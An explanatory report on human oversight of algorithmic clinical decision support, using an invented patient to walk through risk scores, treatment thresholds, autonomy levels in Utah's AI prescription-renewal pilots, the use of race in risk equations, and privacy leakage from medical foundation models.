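# Human oversight of algorithmic clinical decision support

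## What these systems recommend and where people can intervene

A clinical decision support system is software that gives a clinician a prediction or recommendation about a particular patient. Developers built the first ones more than 40 years ago. Most now run inside the electronic health record, the program that stores patients' notes, test results and prescriptions. By 2017, more than 90% of US hospitals and 80% of clinics had a record system with some decision support, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). The software helps with tasks such as picking an antibiotic, setting a dose, choosing a blood test for a suspected clot in the lung, and spotting ward patients whose vital signs are getting worse.

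Some of the recommendations are wrong, and some systems are wrong more often about one group of patients than another. Laws, guidelines and manufacturers mostly address this through human review, in which a person examines the recommendation before it takes effect and can accept, change or reject it. Its effectiveness depends on whether the person sees the case, when they see it, and what information they have that the software lacks.

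### From the record to the prescription

Helen Marsh, an invented patient, is 61, lives in England and gave up smoking four months ago. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, tells general practices to search their records for people at high risk of cardiovascular disease (heart attacks, strokes and related conditions). Her practice's search puts her ten-year risk above 10%, so the practice invites her for a full assessment. She can decline the invitation, but she chooses to go.

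Helen's doctor runs QRISK3, an equation that estimates a person's probability of having a heart attack or stroke within ten years from facts such as age, cholesterol, body mass index, ethnicity and family history. Helen's result is 12%. If the equation is accurate for people like her, about 12 of every 100 people with her recorded characteristics will have a heart attack or stroke in that time, but her doctor can't tell from the result whether Helen will be one of them. NICE's committee judged QRISK3 the best of the tools that researchers had evaluated in the UK, but agreed that no tool is very good at distinguishing people who will have a heart attack or stroke from those who won't.

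To turn the prediction into a recommendation, somebody has to set a treatment threshold, the predicted risk at or above which the system recommends acting. NICE sets it at 10% (*Quality statement 3*), and the doctor should offer patients at or above that level 20 mg of atorvastatin, a statin, which lowers cholesterol. If the threshold were 15%, the system would not recommend a statin for Helen, whose predicted risk is 12%. A doctor who disagrees with the recommendation to offer Helen a statin may therefore think that 12% is the wrong figure for her, or may accept the figure but think it too low to justify a daily pill.

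The recommendation also has to reach the doctor's screen. In English practices, the record software can do the calculation itself. Where the decision support is a separate program, CDS Hooks, a specification from the health-data standards organisation HL7, is one way to connect it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, describes the sequence. An event in the clinician's work, such as opening a patient's record or signing an order, triggers a call to the decision service. The service requests the relevant data from the server that holds them, processes them and returns one or more "cards", which the record software displays. If the service has no guidance, it returns an empty list and no card appears. Doctors can question only the recommendations they see, so they have nothing to review when one that should have appeared is missing.

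Helen's doctor sees the 12% and the advice to offer a statin. NICE warns that risk tools may underestimate risk for several groups, including people with severe mental illness, people being treated for HIV and people who have recently stopped smoking, so Helen's real risk may be higher. In another patient, frailty or a long list of other medicines might be a reason not to offer one. A clinician's decision to act against the system's recommendation, such as by not offering the statin, is called an override. In version 2.0 of CDS Hooks, HL7 added a way to record the reasons for overrides.

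She might instead accept the advice without asking whether it suits Helen. That would be automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough scrutiny, including when it is wrong. The record looks the same whether a clinician accepts advice carefully or carelessly, which makes the bias hard to study in ordinary practice. Adding explanations to the software's recommendations does not always help. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, but can also lead them to trust incorrect recommendations too much.

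The doctor then discusses the statin with Helen before a decision is made. NICE wants this discussion to cover the risks and benefits in absolute terms over ten years, and to take account of the patient's preferences. Helen may want to try changing her diet first and then have her risk reassessed. If she refuses the statin, the doctor records her choice and advises a reassessment in future. Her refusal is not an override, because the recommendation was to *offer* the drug and the doctor did so.

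If Helen agrees, the doctor arranges baseline blood tests and writes the prescription. At this point, a second decision support system may check for dangerous combinations of medicines. HL7's *Potential Drug-Drug Interaction (PDDI) Clinical Decision Support* describes such a check, which starts when a clinician selects or signs a medication order. This second system works on quite different principles from the first.

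### What the reviewer has to look at

The interaction check is a fixed rule in which someone has specified a condition and a response. AHRQ gives the example of a rule that warns the prescriber if the patient has a documented allergy to the drug. A doctor can understand such a rule and see at once whether it applies. The usual problem is alert fatigue, in which clinicians who get too many warnings, or badly aimed ones, start dismissing the useful ones too.

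QRISK3 is a statistical risk score that weights each fact about a patient using the records of many earlier patients. A 61-year-old who has just stopped smoking gets 12% because of those weights, not because someone wrote a rule for that case. Helen's doctor can check the inputs, which is worthwhile because blank fields can make the score too high, but she cannot check the weights by examining Helen.

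Image classifiers learn from large sets of pictures to sort new ones into categories, such as normal and abnormal. Oxipit's ChestLink does this for chest X-rays and has European certification. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), which argues that AI should be a teammate of doctors and not a replacement, reports that ChestLink has a sensitivity of 99.9%. That would mean it misses one in every 1,000 X-rays that contain an abnormality, but sensitivity doesn't measure how many healthy people it flags. A radiologist can check ChestLink's output by looking at the X-ray, which Helen's doctor can't do with a ten-year risk because it isn't visible.

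Large language models are trained on enormous amounts of writing and produce text by predicting which words are likely to come next. The most disputed example in 2026 is Doctronic, a chatbot. Utah was the first US state to let software of this kind renew prescriptions without a doctor, as Constantin reported in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026). The software checks the patient's prescription history, asks clinical questions and, if the case looks suitable, renews a medicine that a licensed provider has already prescribed. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) counts 192 eligible drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. A reviewer has both the conversation and the conclusion to assess, and fluent text is not evidence that the conclusion is right.

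### Approving cases, handling exceptions, supervising totals

The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) sets out a plan to reduce the human role in prescription renewals over three phases. In phase one, a licensed physician reviews and approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, the physician checks the prescription soon after it has gone out. In phase three, the software renews prescriptions semi-autonomously and clinicians review a random sample.

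The phrase "without a doctor" describes the pilot's intended final stage. Physicians were still checking the renewals when Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covered the first five months of results, released in May 2026. Accounts differ on how long physicians will check every renewal. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* puts the limit at the first 250 patients, while Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* puts it at the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be far more.

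Having a person approve each case gives them the most control but takes the most labour. In those first five months, Doctronic's software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the rest to a physician, TechTarget reported. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare. However, they were Doctronic's own physicians and the sample was small; the state has begun an independent review. Some hospitals expect to stop approving each case for routine work. At NYU Langone Health in New York, an AI assistant helps adjust the doses of patients who measure their blood pressure at home. A person still handles each change, but Devin Mann, who directs digital health innovation there, told MedCity News (2026) that he expects no human to be doing so in five years.

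In exception handling, the software deals with ordinary cases and a person handles the rest. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the software act alone on a subset of patients and support the clinician on the others. The rule that divides the cases is called a deferral rule. In a second Utah pilot, run by the company Legion, the software must hand the patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidality, mania, pregnancy or severe adverse effects, or if the patient asks, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. UpDoc, which the US Food and Drug Administration cleared in 2025, gives insulin-dose instructions to adults with type 2 diabetes. Clinicians set the targets and limits, and the system may withhold advice or direct the patient to seek help, according to Hindustan Times' *AI is neither poison nor panacea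 for doctors*. These arrangements work only as well as their deferral rules, which won't send a clinician the patient whose case is unusual in a way nobody thought to list.

Aggregate supervision means monitoring rates and samples. Legion introduces it in stages. A physician reviews the first 250 requests before they are acted on and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them, so five disagreements are too many. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and the required agreement rises to above 99%. After that, random samples are reviewed monthly. A sample drawn next month comes too late for the individual patient, but aggregate supervision can expose problems that case-by-case approval hides. Helen's doctor cannot tell from her case alone whether QRISK3 underestimates risk for women like her, though someone with ten thousand records might.

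Physicians' agreement with the software is an unreliable measure for deciding when to loosen control, because they may agree out of automation bias. A bad system would pass a 98% agreement threshold if a tired reviewer approved everything.

The Utah pilots remain in dispute. Constantin reported in July 2026 that the state's medical board wants the Doctronic pilot halted, but by October the programme had grown to four companies. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

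### Five levels of autonomy

*From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint article in the Journal of Medical Internet Research, proposes a scale for describing such arrangements. The scale is based mainly on who has authority to carry out an action and whether a person has to authorise it each time.

| Level | Name | What the software may do | A case that fits |
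|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Present information | A graph of Helen's cholesterol results |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommend an action that the clinician then carries out | The prompt to offer Helen a statin |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare an action that is ready to run once a person authorises it | Doctronic in phase one |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Act within set limits, with no authorisation of each case at the time | Doctronic in phases two and three; UpDoc |
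| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage care over time and adapt as it goes | Hypothetical software that runs Helen's treatment for years and changes her drugs as results arrive |

A person authorises each case at A2 but no longer does at A3. The difference can be small in practice. In Doctronic's phase two, a physician still checks every renewal, but only after the prescription has gone out, so under Liu and Liu's definitions the software has acted on delegated authority. Nor is the physician's check human review in the strict sense, which happens before a recommendation takes effect.

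The step from A1 to A2 is less conspicuous but may matter as much in daily work. The doctor has to write the prescription at A1 but only has to confirm one at A2. Software from Epic, a large supplier of health records, can already look up clinical data and fill in sets of orders in advance, according to *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, a guide for academic medical centres. Liu and Liu require the authorisation at A2 to be explicit, informed and specific to the case. If a doctor clicks to confirm an order without looking at it, her authorisation is explicit but not informed, and a system where this happens often is closer to A3 than its documentation suggests. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* similarly warns against a "nominal final review" and argues that oversight is most meaningful before irreversible or high-consequence actions.

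Each level on the scale applies to one task and one action in one workflow, so a single product can be at A1 for diagnosis and A3 for refills. The level does not indicate whether the product is safe. Liu and Liu regard greater autonomy as optional and think A1 or A2 may remain right for some tasks. They also call for independent tests of whether different people would classify the same system the same way. In a non-binding framework of 13 October 2026, the American Medical Association says that software should gain clinical authority through evidence, and that oversight can change as the evidence does (Kallur, *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*).

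Some believe that human review protects patients. *AI liability*, an opinion piece in Becker's Hospital Review, argues that clinicians should keep making the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment because oversight prevents silent failures. Sceptics think that review as practised is largely symbolic. They can cite *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance*, which finds that existing governance frameworks do not clearly define what level of review remains meaningful as systems gain autonomy. Others hold that compulsory review can make good systems worse. Southwick reported this view in *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), an interview with the University of Pennsylvania professor, who expects autonomous software to outperform clinicians.

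## From population data to a recommendation for one patient

Helen's doctor calculates the 12% in a few seconds. The developers of QRISK3 had determined most of the calculation years earlier by choosing whose records to use, which outcome to predict and which facts about a patient to include. NICE then chose the threshold. Any of these choices can be wrong for a patient who differs from the average, and a doctor can detect only some of the errors in the consulting room.

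### Choosing the sample, the label and the inputs

Developers build a model from the records of a sample of past patients, and its predictions are most reliable for people who resemble them. PREVENT, a set of equations from the American Heart Association that estimate cardiovascular risk much as QRISK3 does, comes from the records of 3.2 million adults. According to *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities*, 13% of them were Black, 5% Hispanic and 3% Asian. Although even 3% of that sample is nearly 100,000 people, predictions can still be poor for a group that differs medically from the rest.

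*Prediction of Cardiovascular Risk Among People with HIV Using the PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with the older pooled cohort equations. PREVENT estimated lower risks for people with HIV, although earlier research had found that the older equations already underestimated their risk. The study had no data on later heart attacks, so it could not test either set of equations directly. A doctor who knows that her patient has HIV may also know that the score is probably too low, but she can't tell by how much.

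A model is trained to predict a recorded outcome, called the label, which may differ from what clinicians care about. QRISK3 predicts heart attacks and strokes, which Helen's doctor wants to prevent. Other labels record what staff decided. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department to build and test a model that predicts whether a patient will be admitted. The hospital had admitted 43% of White patients, 29% of Black patients and 25% of Hispanic patients. If some of the patients it sent home needed a bed, their label would still be "not admitted", and a model that predicted the label perfectly would repeat those mistakes. Developers of a widely used care-programme algorithm had a similar problem when they predicted cost instead of illness.

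A clinician can understand the difference between being admitted and needing admission without any statistics, but she needs to know which outcome the model was trained to predict. A screen that shows only "risk: 30%" omits this information.

The model's inputs are facts about each patient, and some are less accurate for some groups. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* (2026) reviews research which found that pulse oximeters, the finger clips that estimate oxygen in the blood, have errors that differ by race, and that the low oxygen levels they miss carry a higher risk of death. A blank family history field may mean that no relative had the disease or that nobody asked. A doctor has her best chance of catching an error in the inputs, because she can ask Helen about her parents or repeat a measurement.

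### Fitting and calibrating the model

Many clinical models use logistic regression, which gives each input a weight, adds up the weighted inputs and converts the total into a probability. Fitting the model means finding the weights that bring its predictions as close as possible to what happened across the whole sample. A large group influences the weights more than a small one, so if high blood pressure is more dangerous in the small group, its weight will mostly reflect its effect in the large one. A doctor can't detect this by examining one patient, just as they can't check QRISK3's weights that way.

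Developers then check calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed rates. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of heart attack or stroke for each of 10,000 patients, and 1,000 of them go on to have one. The predicted and observed rates match overall, but they can differ when the patients are separated into two groups.

| Group | Patients scored at 10% | Heart attacks and strokes | Observed rate |
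|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 810 | 9% |
| B | 1,000 | 190 | 19% |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |

The score is slightly too high for group A and only about half what it should be for group B. This doesn't show in the overall figure because group A is nine times as large.

A single doctor would struggle to notice that the score underestimates risk in group B. If she has 20 patients from that group, each with a score of 10%, the score implies two heart attacks or strokes among them over ten years, and she should expect about four. But even if the score were right, four or more would happen by chance about 13% of the time. She would also have to keep count for a decade, during which some of the patients would move away or start treatment.

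Some calibration errors affect everyone. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (2025) describes a health system that trained a model on equal numbers of patients with and without an emergency visit or unplanned hospital stay. Far fewer than half of its patients have such an event, so the predicted risks were far too high. Developers can correct an error like this by comparing the predictions with the overall event rate. To find the error in group B, they also have to record who belongs to the group and check its predictions separately.

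### Where the threshold comes from

A threshold depends on the harm of treating someone needlessly relative to the benefit of treating someone who needs it. Let C be the net harm, such as side effects and the nuisance of a daily pill, of treating someone who would not have had the event. Let B be the net benefit of treating someone who would have had it. B is an average, since a statin prevents only some heart attacks.

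If a patient's risk is p, treatment brings the benefit B with probability p and the harm C with probability 1 − p. Treatment is worthwhile on average when

pB > (1 − p)C.

Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the treatment threshold is

t = C / (C + B).

Suppose the benefit is nine times the harm, so C:B is 1:9. The threshold is then 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Among 100 patients with Helen's risk of 12%, 12 gain nine units each and 88 lose one unit each. That is 108 units of benefit against 88 of harm, so the system recommends treatment. At a risk of 8%, there would be 72 units of benefit against 92 of harm, and treatment would do more harm than good. At exactly 10%, benefit and harm are equal, which is why *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* (2026) describes the threshold as the point where a decision maker is indifferent.

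The calculation also works backwards. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that if doctors treat at a risk of 5%, they are acting as though leaving the disease untreated were 19 times worse than treating someone unnecessarily. *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives the example of a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary invasive procedure, which puts the threshold at 20%. The threshold is the easiest of the choices behind a recommendation for a doctor to question, because she can look it up and work out the ratio it implies. Helen may weigh a daily pill differently, which would give her a different threshold.

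All of this assumes that p matches the real event rate. With a threshold of 10%, the software would recommend treatment for all 10,000 patients in the calibration example. For every 100 people in group A, treatment would bring 81 units of benefit and 91 of harm, so they would be slightly better off untreated. For every 100 people in group B, it would bring 171 units of benefit and 81 of harm. With a threshold of 15%, the software would recommend treatment for nobody, even though people in group B, whose event rate is 19%, would benefit from it on balance.

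### One patient can have several correct risks

The 19% risk for group B is also an average, rather than the "true" risk of each person in it. Some people in the group have a parent who died young of heart disease and some don't. If developers added that fact, the group might split into people at 30% and people at 15%, and each of those groups would split again with the next fact.

A person belongs to many groups with different event rates, and nothing about the person determines which rate is hers. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Manski's *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) expresses it in notation. P<sub>x</sub> is the probability of disease among people with characteristics x, and P<sub>xz</sub> is the probability among those who also belong to racial group z. The two can differ for the same patient and both be correct, because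 they are based on different information.

Adding more facts about Helen doesn't lead to a final answer, because the only person like her in every respect is Helen herself, and she will either have a heart attack or not. The developers would run out of people to count long before they reached that point.

There is no fact about whether 12% is Helen's real risk. Researchers can check only whether it matches the rate among people with her recorded characteristics. Helen's doctor can consider whether something missing from the equation, such as how recently Helen quit smoking, would move her across the threshold. The doctor has this information, though she may have to guess how much it affects Helen's risk.

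### Equally accurate models can disagree about one person

Even if everyone agrees on the inputs, a patient's score depends on which people happened to be in the sample used to build the model. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) measured this effect using data on 40,830 people who had had a heart attack, of whom 2,851 died within 30 days. They first fitted a model that predicts death from eight facts, such as age and blood pressure. They then created 500 new samples by bootstrapping, which means drawing patients at random from the data, with repeats allowed, until each new sample is as large as the original. They fitted a new model to each sample.

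With the full data, the models mostly gave similar estimates. A patient with a 20% risk under the original model had a risk of about 15% to 25% under the others. When the researchers repeated the exercise with only 500 patients, 35 of whom had died, the estimates for a patient with an original risk of 20% ranged from about 0% to 80%.

The c-statistic, a standard measure of performance, did not reveal the problem. It is the proportion of pairs of one patient who died and one who survived in which the model gives the higher risk to the patient who died. It was 0.82 for the small sample and 0.80 for the full one, and 95% of the models from the small sample had values between 0.77 and 0.82. Because the c-statistic averages over all patients, large changes in one person's predicted risk barely affect it. With a treatment threshold of 10%, some patients whose risk the small-sample model estimated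 at 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold under another model.

Instability tends to be worse for groups with few members in the sample. It also leads to poor calibration in new patients, as Riley and Collins (2023) found in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*. However, Riley and colleagues accept that an unstable model can be useful. Prescribing statins to people whose predicted risk is above 10% may reduce heart disease across the UK even if some individuals' scores are unreliable. This is a good reason for a health service to use the model, but it is less helpful to a patient deciding whether to take a statin.

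A hospital could check a prediction by running several models and seeing whether they agree. If they don't, the patient's result depends on which model the hospital happens to use. But *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) points out that models can also agree because they share the same error, so agreement doesn't prove that a prediction is right.

The number of models compared also matters. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found a gap between two models, a logistic regression and a random forest (which averages many decision trees), in 5.7% of patient subgroups. With five models, at least one pair differed in 42.4% of subgroups, though not all five met the study's standard for being equally good. The study also ranked subgroups by their risk of such gaps, but the ranking in one part of the data had almost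 no correlation with the ranking in another (0.032).

A doctor can see this uncertainty only if the software displays it. CRASH, a tool for patients with traumatic brain injury, displays an interval with each estimate. For one hypothetical 54-year-old, it estimates a 59% risk of death or severe disability within six months, with an interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. IMPACT, another tool for the same injury, gives a single figure. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues argue that every model should indicate its uncertainty, although they don't think doctors should always pass it on to patients.

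Accounting for uncertainty can change the recommendation. In one example, a patient wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is at least 5%. The fitted equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the plausible versions of the equation is 4.7%, so the recommendation changes to no biopsy. The intervals around such estimates cover only sampling uncertainty, so a model built on a very large sample with a bad label would give a narrow interval around the wrong number.

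### Taking race out of the equations

Race is the most disputed input. Equations that estimate how well the kidneys filter blood used to include a correction for Black patients. The correction made their kidneys appear healthier than they were and contributed to delays in joining transplant waiting lists, according to research cited in *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity*. Kidney medicine and obstetrics moved quickly to drop race from their algorithms by 2021, according to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (2025). In 2023, the European Respiratory Society and the American Thoracic Society endorsed lung-function equations that omit race. PREVENT also leaves race out and offers an index of social deprivation as an optional input.

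Those who want race removed argue that it is a social rather than biological category, that nobody has shown it causes the diseases in question, that using it may entrench inequality, and that many people find it offensive. Manski's *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) answers the first two points by arguing that prediction requires only a statistical association. If race is associated with a disease, knowing a patient's race improves the estimate, whatever the reason for the association.

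The strongest evidence on this side concerns calibration. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) compares diabetes models with and without race and ethnicity. The model without them underestimates risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimates it for White patients, much as in the example of groups A and B. Including race and ethnicity removes these errors. Race may also make up for gaps in other inputs, such as family history, which is less well recorded for some groups. The Association of Health Care Journalists article *New study suggests that sometimes, a race-based algorithm could improve health equity* covers a study suggesting that including race could reduce the resulting inequity.

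Better calibration may not change many decisions, however. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) found that the vast majority of people get the same screening recommendation with or without race in the model. Those whose recommendation changes tend to be close to the threshold, where the choice makes little difference. Under the threshold formula, a patient whose estimated risk rises from 9% to 11% gets a different recommendation, but treating 100 such patients brings 99 units of benefit and 89 of harm, a net gain of only 10 units. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025), by the same researchers, adds that race may matter more when a service is rationed. It assumes for illustration that the models with race are accurate, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

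Manski's argument applies to prediction within a population, and an association in one population may not hold in another. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested lung-function equations that use height. In UK Biobank, a British research database, adjusting for race reduced the average error for Asian people by 48%. In NHANES, a US national health survey, the same adjustment increased it by 1.8%. For Hispanic people in NHANES, the adjustment increased the average error by 22%. The British data had no Hispanic category, so the researchers classified these people as "Other".

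Removing race doesn't always make an equation worse, either. In a cohort of more than 361,000 patients, *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* (2025) found that PREVENT, which doesn't use race, was better calibrated in every racial and ethnic group than the older pooled cohort equations, which do. PREVENT also has newer data and other inputs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing race.

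PREVENT's accuracy still differs between groups. *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups* (2026) compares predicted and observed rates using a measure that equals 1 when they match overall. The value was 0.84 for White patients and 1.18 for Asian patients, so the errors ran in opposite directions. Among Asian patients, it ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asian people to 1.39 for Korean people. Adjusting for a single "Asian" category would therefore leave much of the error in place.

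Whether race improves a prediction also depends on the label. When Licoppe and colleagues added race to their admissions model, its overall accuracy stayed at 77% and it remained generally well calibrated in every group. But of every 100 Black patients whom the hospital had admitted, the model without race identified 54 and the model with race only 43. For Hispanic patients, the figure fell from 49 to 39. The hospital had admitted these patients less often, so race helped to predict its decisions. The lower scores are accurate if the hospital was right to send more of them home, but if it was wrong, adding race made the model better at reproducing its mistake. The admission records can't show whether the hospital was right, so good calibration is a much weaker argument for including race here than it is for diabetes.

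### When personal details make predictions worse

Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) found in *When Personalization Harms Performance* that some groups get less accurate predictions when a model uses their age, sex or HIV status, although patients who disclose this information might reasonably expect more accurate ones. The researchers trained two models, one with age and sex and one without, to screen 1,152 people for sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep.

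| Group | Error without age and sex | Error with age and sex |
|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
| Women over 60 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Adding age and sex reduced the overall error but increased it for young men and older women. These errors were measured on the training data, but the researchers saw the same pattern in the test data. They then used logistic regression on six clinical datasets, adding group attributes in the usual way. In four of the six, at least one group had a statistically significant increase in errors or would have done better by reporting a different group.

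An invented example in the paper shows how this happens. Among 101 people, all the young men and older women have a disease, and none of the young women or older men do. A model that doesn't use age or sex classes everyone as healthy and is wrong about 50 people. A model with separate terms for age and sex can add risk for being young and for being female, but it cannot subtract risk for being both. The best such model is wrong about only 24 people, all of them healthy young women whom it classes as ill.

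Developers can add a term for each combination of age and sex, or build a separate model for each group, but each separate model has less training data. No technique prevented the harm in every dataset. A simpler remedy is to use the model that omits personal attributes for any group that does better with it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested a model that predicts death in 2,066 critically ill patients with kidney injury. Adding sex and race significantly worsened predictions for Black men and for men whose race was recorded as "other". The error rate for men in the "other" category would have been 5.6 percentage points lower if they had reported any different race. A clinician at the bedside would not have noticed the worse predictions, because she would have seen only one prediction for each patient. The researchers conclude that a model should include race only where there is evidence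 that it helps, but that hospitals should still collect data on race to check how models perform.

That evidence can be very hard to get. In *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025) calculated how much data such a test requires. In one case study, a model predicts whether an intensive-care patient will stay more than three days. Adding age and race to the model appeared to increase its error by 2.2 percentage points for non-White patients aged 18 to 45, and to reduce it slightly for White patients. But the younger non-White group had only 696 people. The researchers calculated that any test of whether the change reduced the error by at least 0.2 percentage points for every group would be wrong at least 40% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

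The researchers' formula gives the minimum group size. Each of four equal groups would need about 400,000 patients to reduce the test's error to 25%, and would still need about 16,000 to detect a gain of one percentage point. The prospects are better for some tasks, such as predicting the length of stay itself, where all four groups appeared to gain and the researchers found no such barrier to testing the gain.

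Where no test is feasible, whether to include race depends on which side has the burden of proof. Under the rule that Suriyakumar and colleagues propose, developers would leave race out because nobody can show that every group gains. Manski's argument implies that they should keep it wherever it improves prediction across the population, even if they can't rule out harm to a small group.

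## How privacy protection changes the model and its review

Reviewers who check whether a model fails one group of patients need to know who belongs to the group and examine many of their records. Patients may have good reasons to keep their records and group membership private. Some privacy protections make these checks harder, and one can also make the model's predictions less accurate.

### What a model takes from patients' records

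QRISK3 uses only a short list of facts about each patient, and its weights are far too few to contain anyone's record.

Newer models take in much more data. In *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026) trained one on the histories of 228,508 hospital patients, which list diagnoses, medicines, procedures and test results in chronological order. It is a foundation model, meaning that developers can adapt it to many tasks. It predicts the next event in a history, and its 49.5 million adjustable numbers give it room to store details of individual patients.

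One privacy risk exists before anyone trains a model, because a record without a name can still identify someone when combined with other information. If Helen's neighbour knows her age, when she gave up smoking and which month she broke her wrist, only one record may fit, and the neighbour can then read the rest of it. Images carry the same risk. *Chasing Your Long Tails* (Suriyakumar, Papernot and colleagues, 2020) cites a case in which researchers identified people by applying facial recognition software to MRI scans.

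The trained model can also expose private information. Its predictions may reveal that a particular person's record was in the training data, because models often make slightly more confident predictions about records they were trained on. This is called membership inference. Knowing that someone's record was included matters little if the data cover everyone who visited a hospital, but if they cover only cancer patients, it reveals that the person has cancer. A model may also memorise parts of records and repeat them in its output.

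### How much the models give away

Models trained on coded records, such as lists of diagnoses and test results, have done fairly well in privacy tests. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) checked whether one such model would reveal infectious diseases, substance abuse or mental health conditions. It flagged nobody when given only a patient's age, but when given the first 50 entries in each record, it flagged 202 patients for a mental health condition, and 72% of those flags were correct.

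A correct guess doesn't prove that the model memorised anything. In one case it predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. To distinguish memorisation from medical inference, Stibbe and colleagues gave the model the start of depressed patients' histories. It went on to produce a depression diagnosis 16.4% of the time for patients in its training data and 16.8% of the time for patients who weren't.

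The researchers also trained a version in which every patient had a random label, A or B. Nothing in the medical history could predict the label, so the model could recover it only by memorising it. The model's c-statistic was 0.549, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. A model deliberately overtrained on 1,000 patients scored almost exactly 1, which showed that the test could detect strong memorisation. The full model therefore had only a weak form of it.

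However, these averages can hide a few patients who are badly exposed. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, measured membership inference for each patient in seven medical datasets. The average attack did little better than guessing, but for some patients success was almost perfect. Larger models carried more risk. On a set of skin images, the proportion of patients with near-perfect attack success rose from zero for the smallest model to one in ten for a much larger one.

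Small groups were often the most exposed. Among the 1% of emergency department records that were easiest to identify as training data, records from Black patients were 31% more common than in the whole dataset. Records from patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes, were 126% more common.

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) questions how much membership inference attacks disclose. Learning that Helen's record is in a dataset reveals her diagnosis only if everyone in it who matches what the attacker already knows about her has the same diagnosis. This is a good argument for a general hospital dataset, but not for a dataset made up entirely of people with one disease, where membership alone reveals the diagnosis.

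Language models trained on clinical notes have leaked far more. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health System to train models to diagnose disease. The models reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected identifying information. When the researchers read 200 outputs, they found 98 further cases of potentially sensitive content, such as diagnoses and family relationships.

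A leak of this kind can also be a clinical error. In *Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues (2026) imagine a doctor who accepts an autocompleted line in a discharge note and puts another patient's name and phone number into it. A careful reader would catch that. In another scenario, a model drafts a summary for a woman with rare blood results, and the medicines it lists may come from an earlier patient's record. Her doctor would have to check every medicine against the chart, because nothing in the text looks wrong.

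### Removing names and keeping records at the hospital

The oldest protection is de-identification, which means removing the details that point to a person. HIPAA, the main US health-privacy law, recognises two methods. In the more common one, a hospital removes 18 categories of identifier, such as names, and must have no actual knowledge that what remains could identify anyone. In the other, an expert determines that the risk of identification is very small.

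Race, disability and language are not among the 18 categories, so a hospital that removes them goes further than the list requires. It may have reason to, since each extra fact makes a record easier to link to a person. But de-identification does not prevent a model from memorising its training data, and in their legal analysis Tonekaboni and colleagues find it unclear how the "actual knowledge" condition applies when a model leaks that data. A hospital that tests its model and finds a leak could therefore weaken its claim that the data were de-identified.

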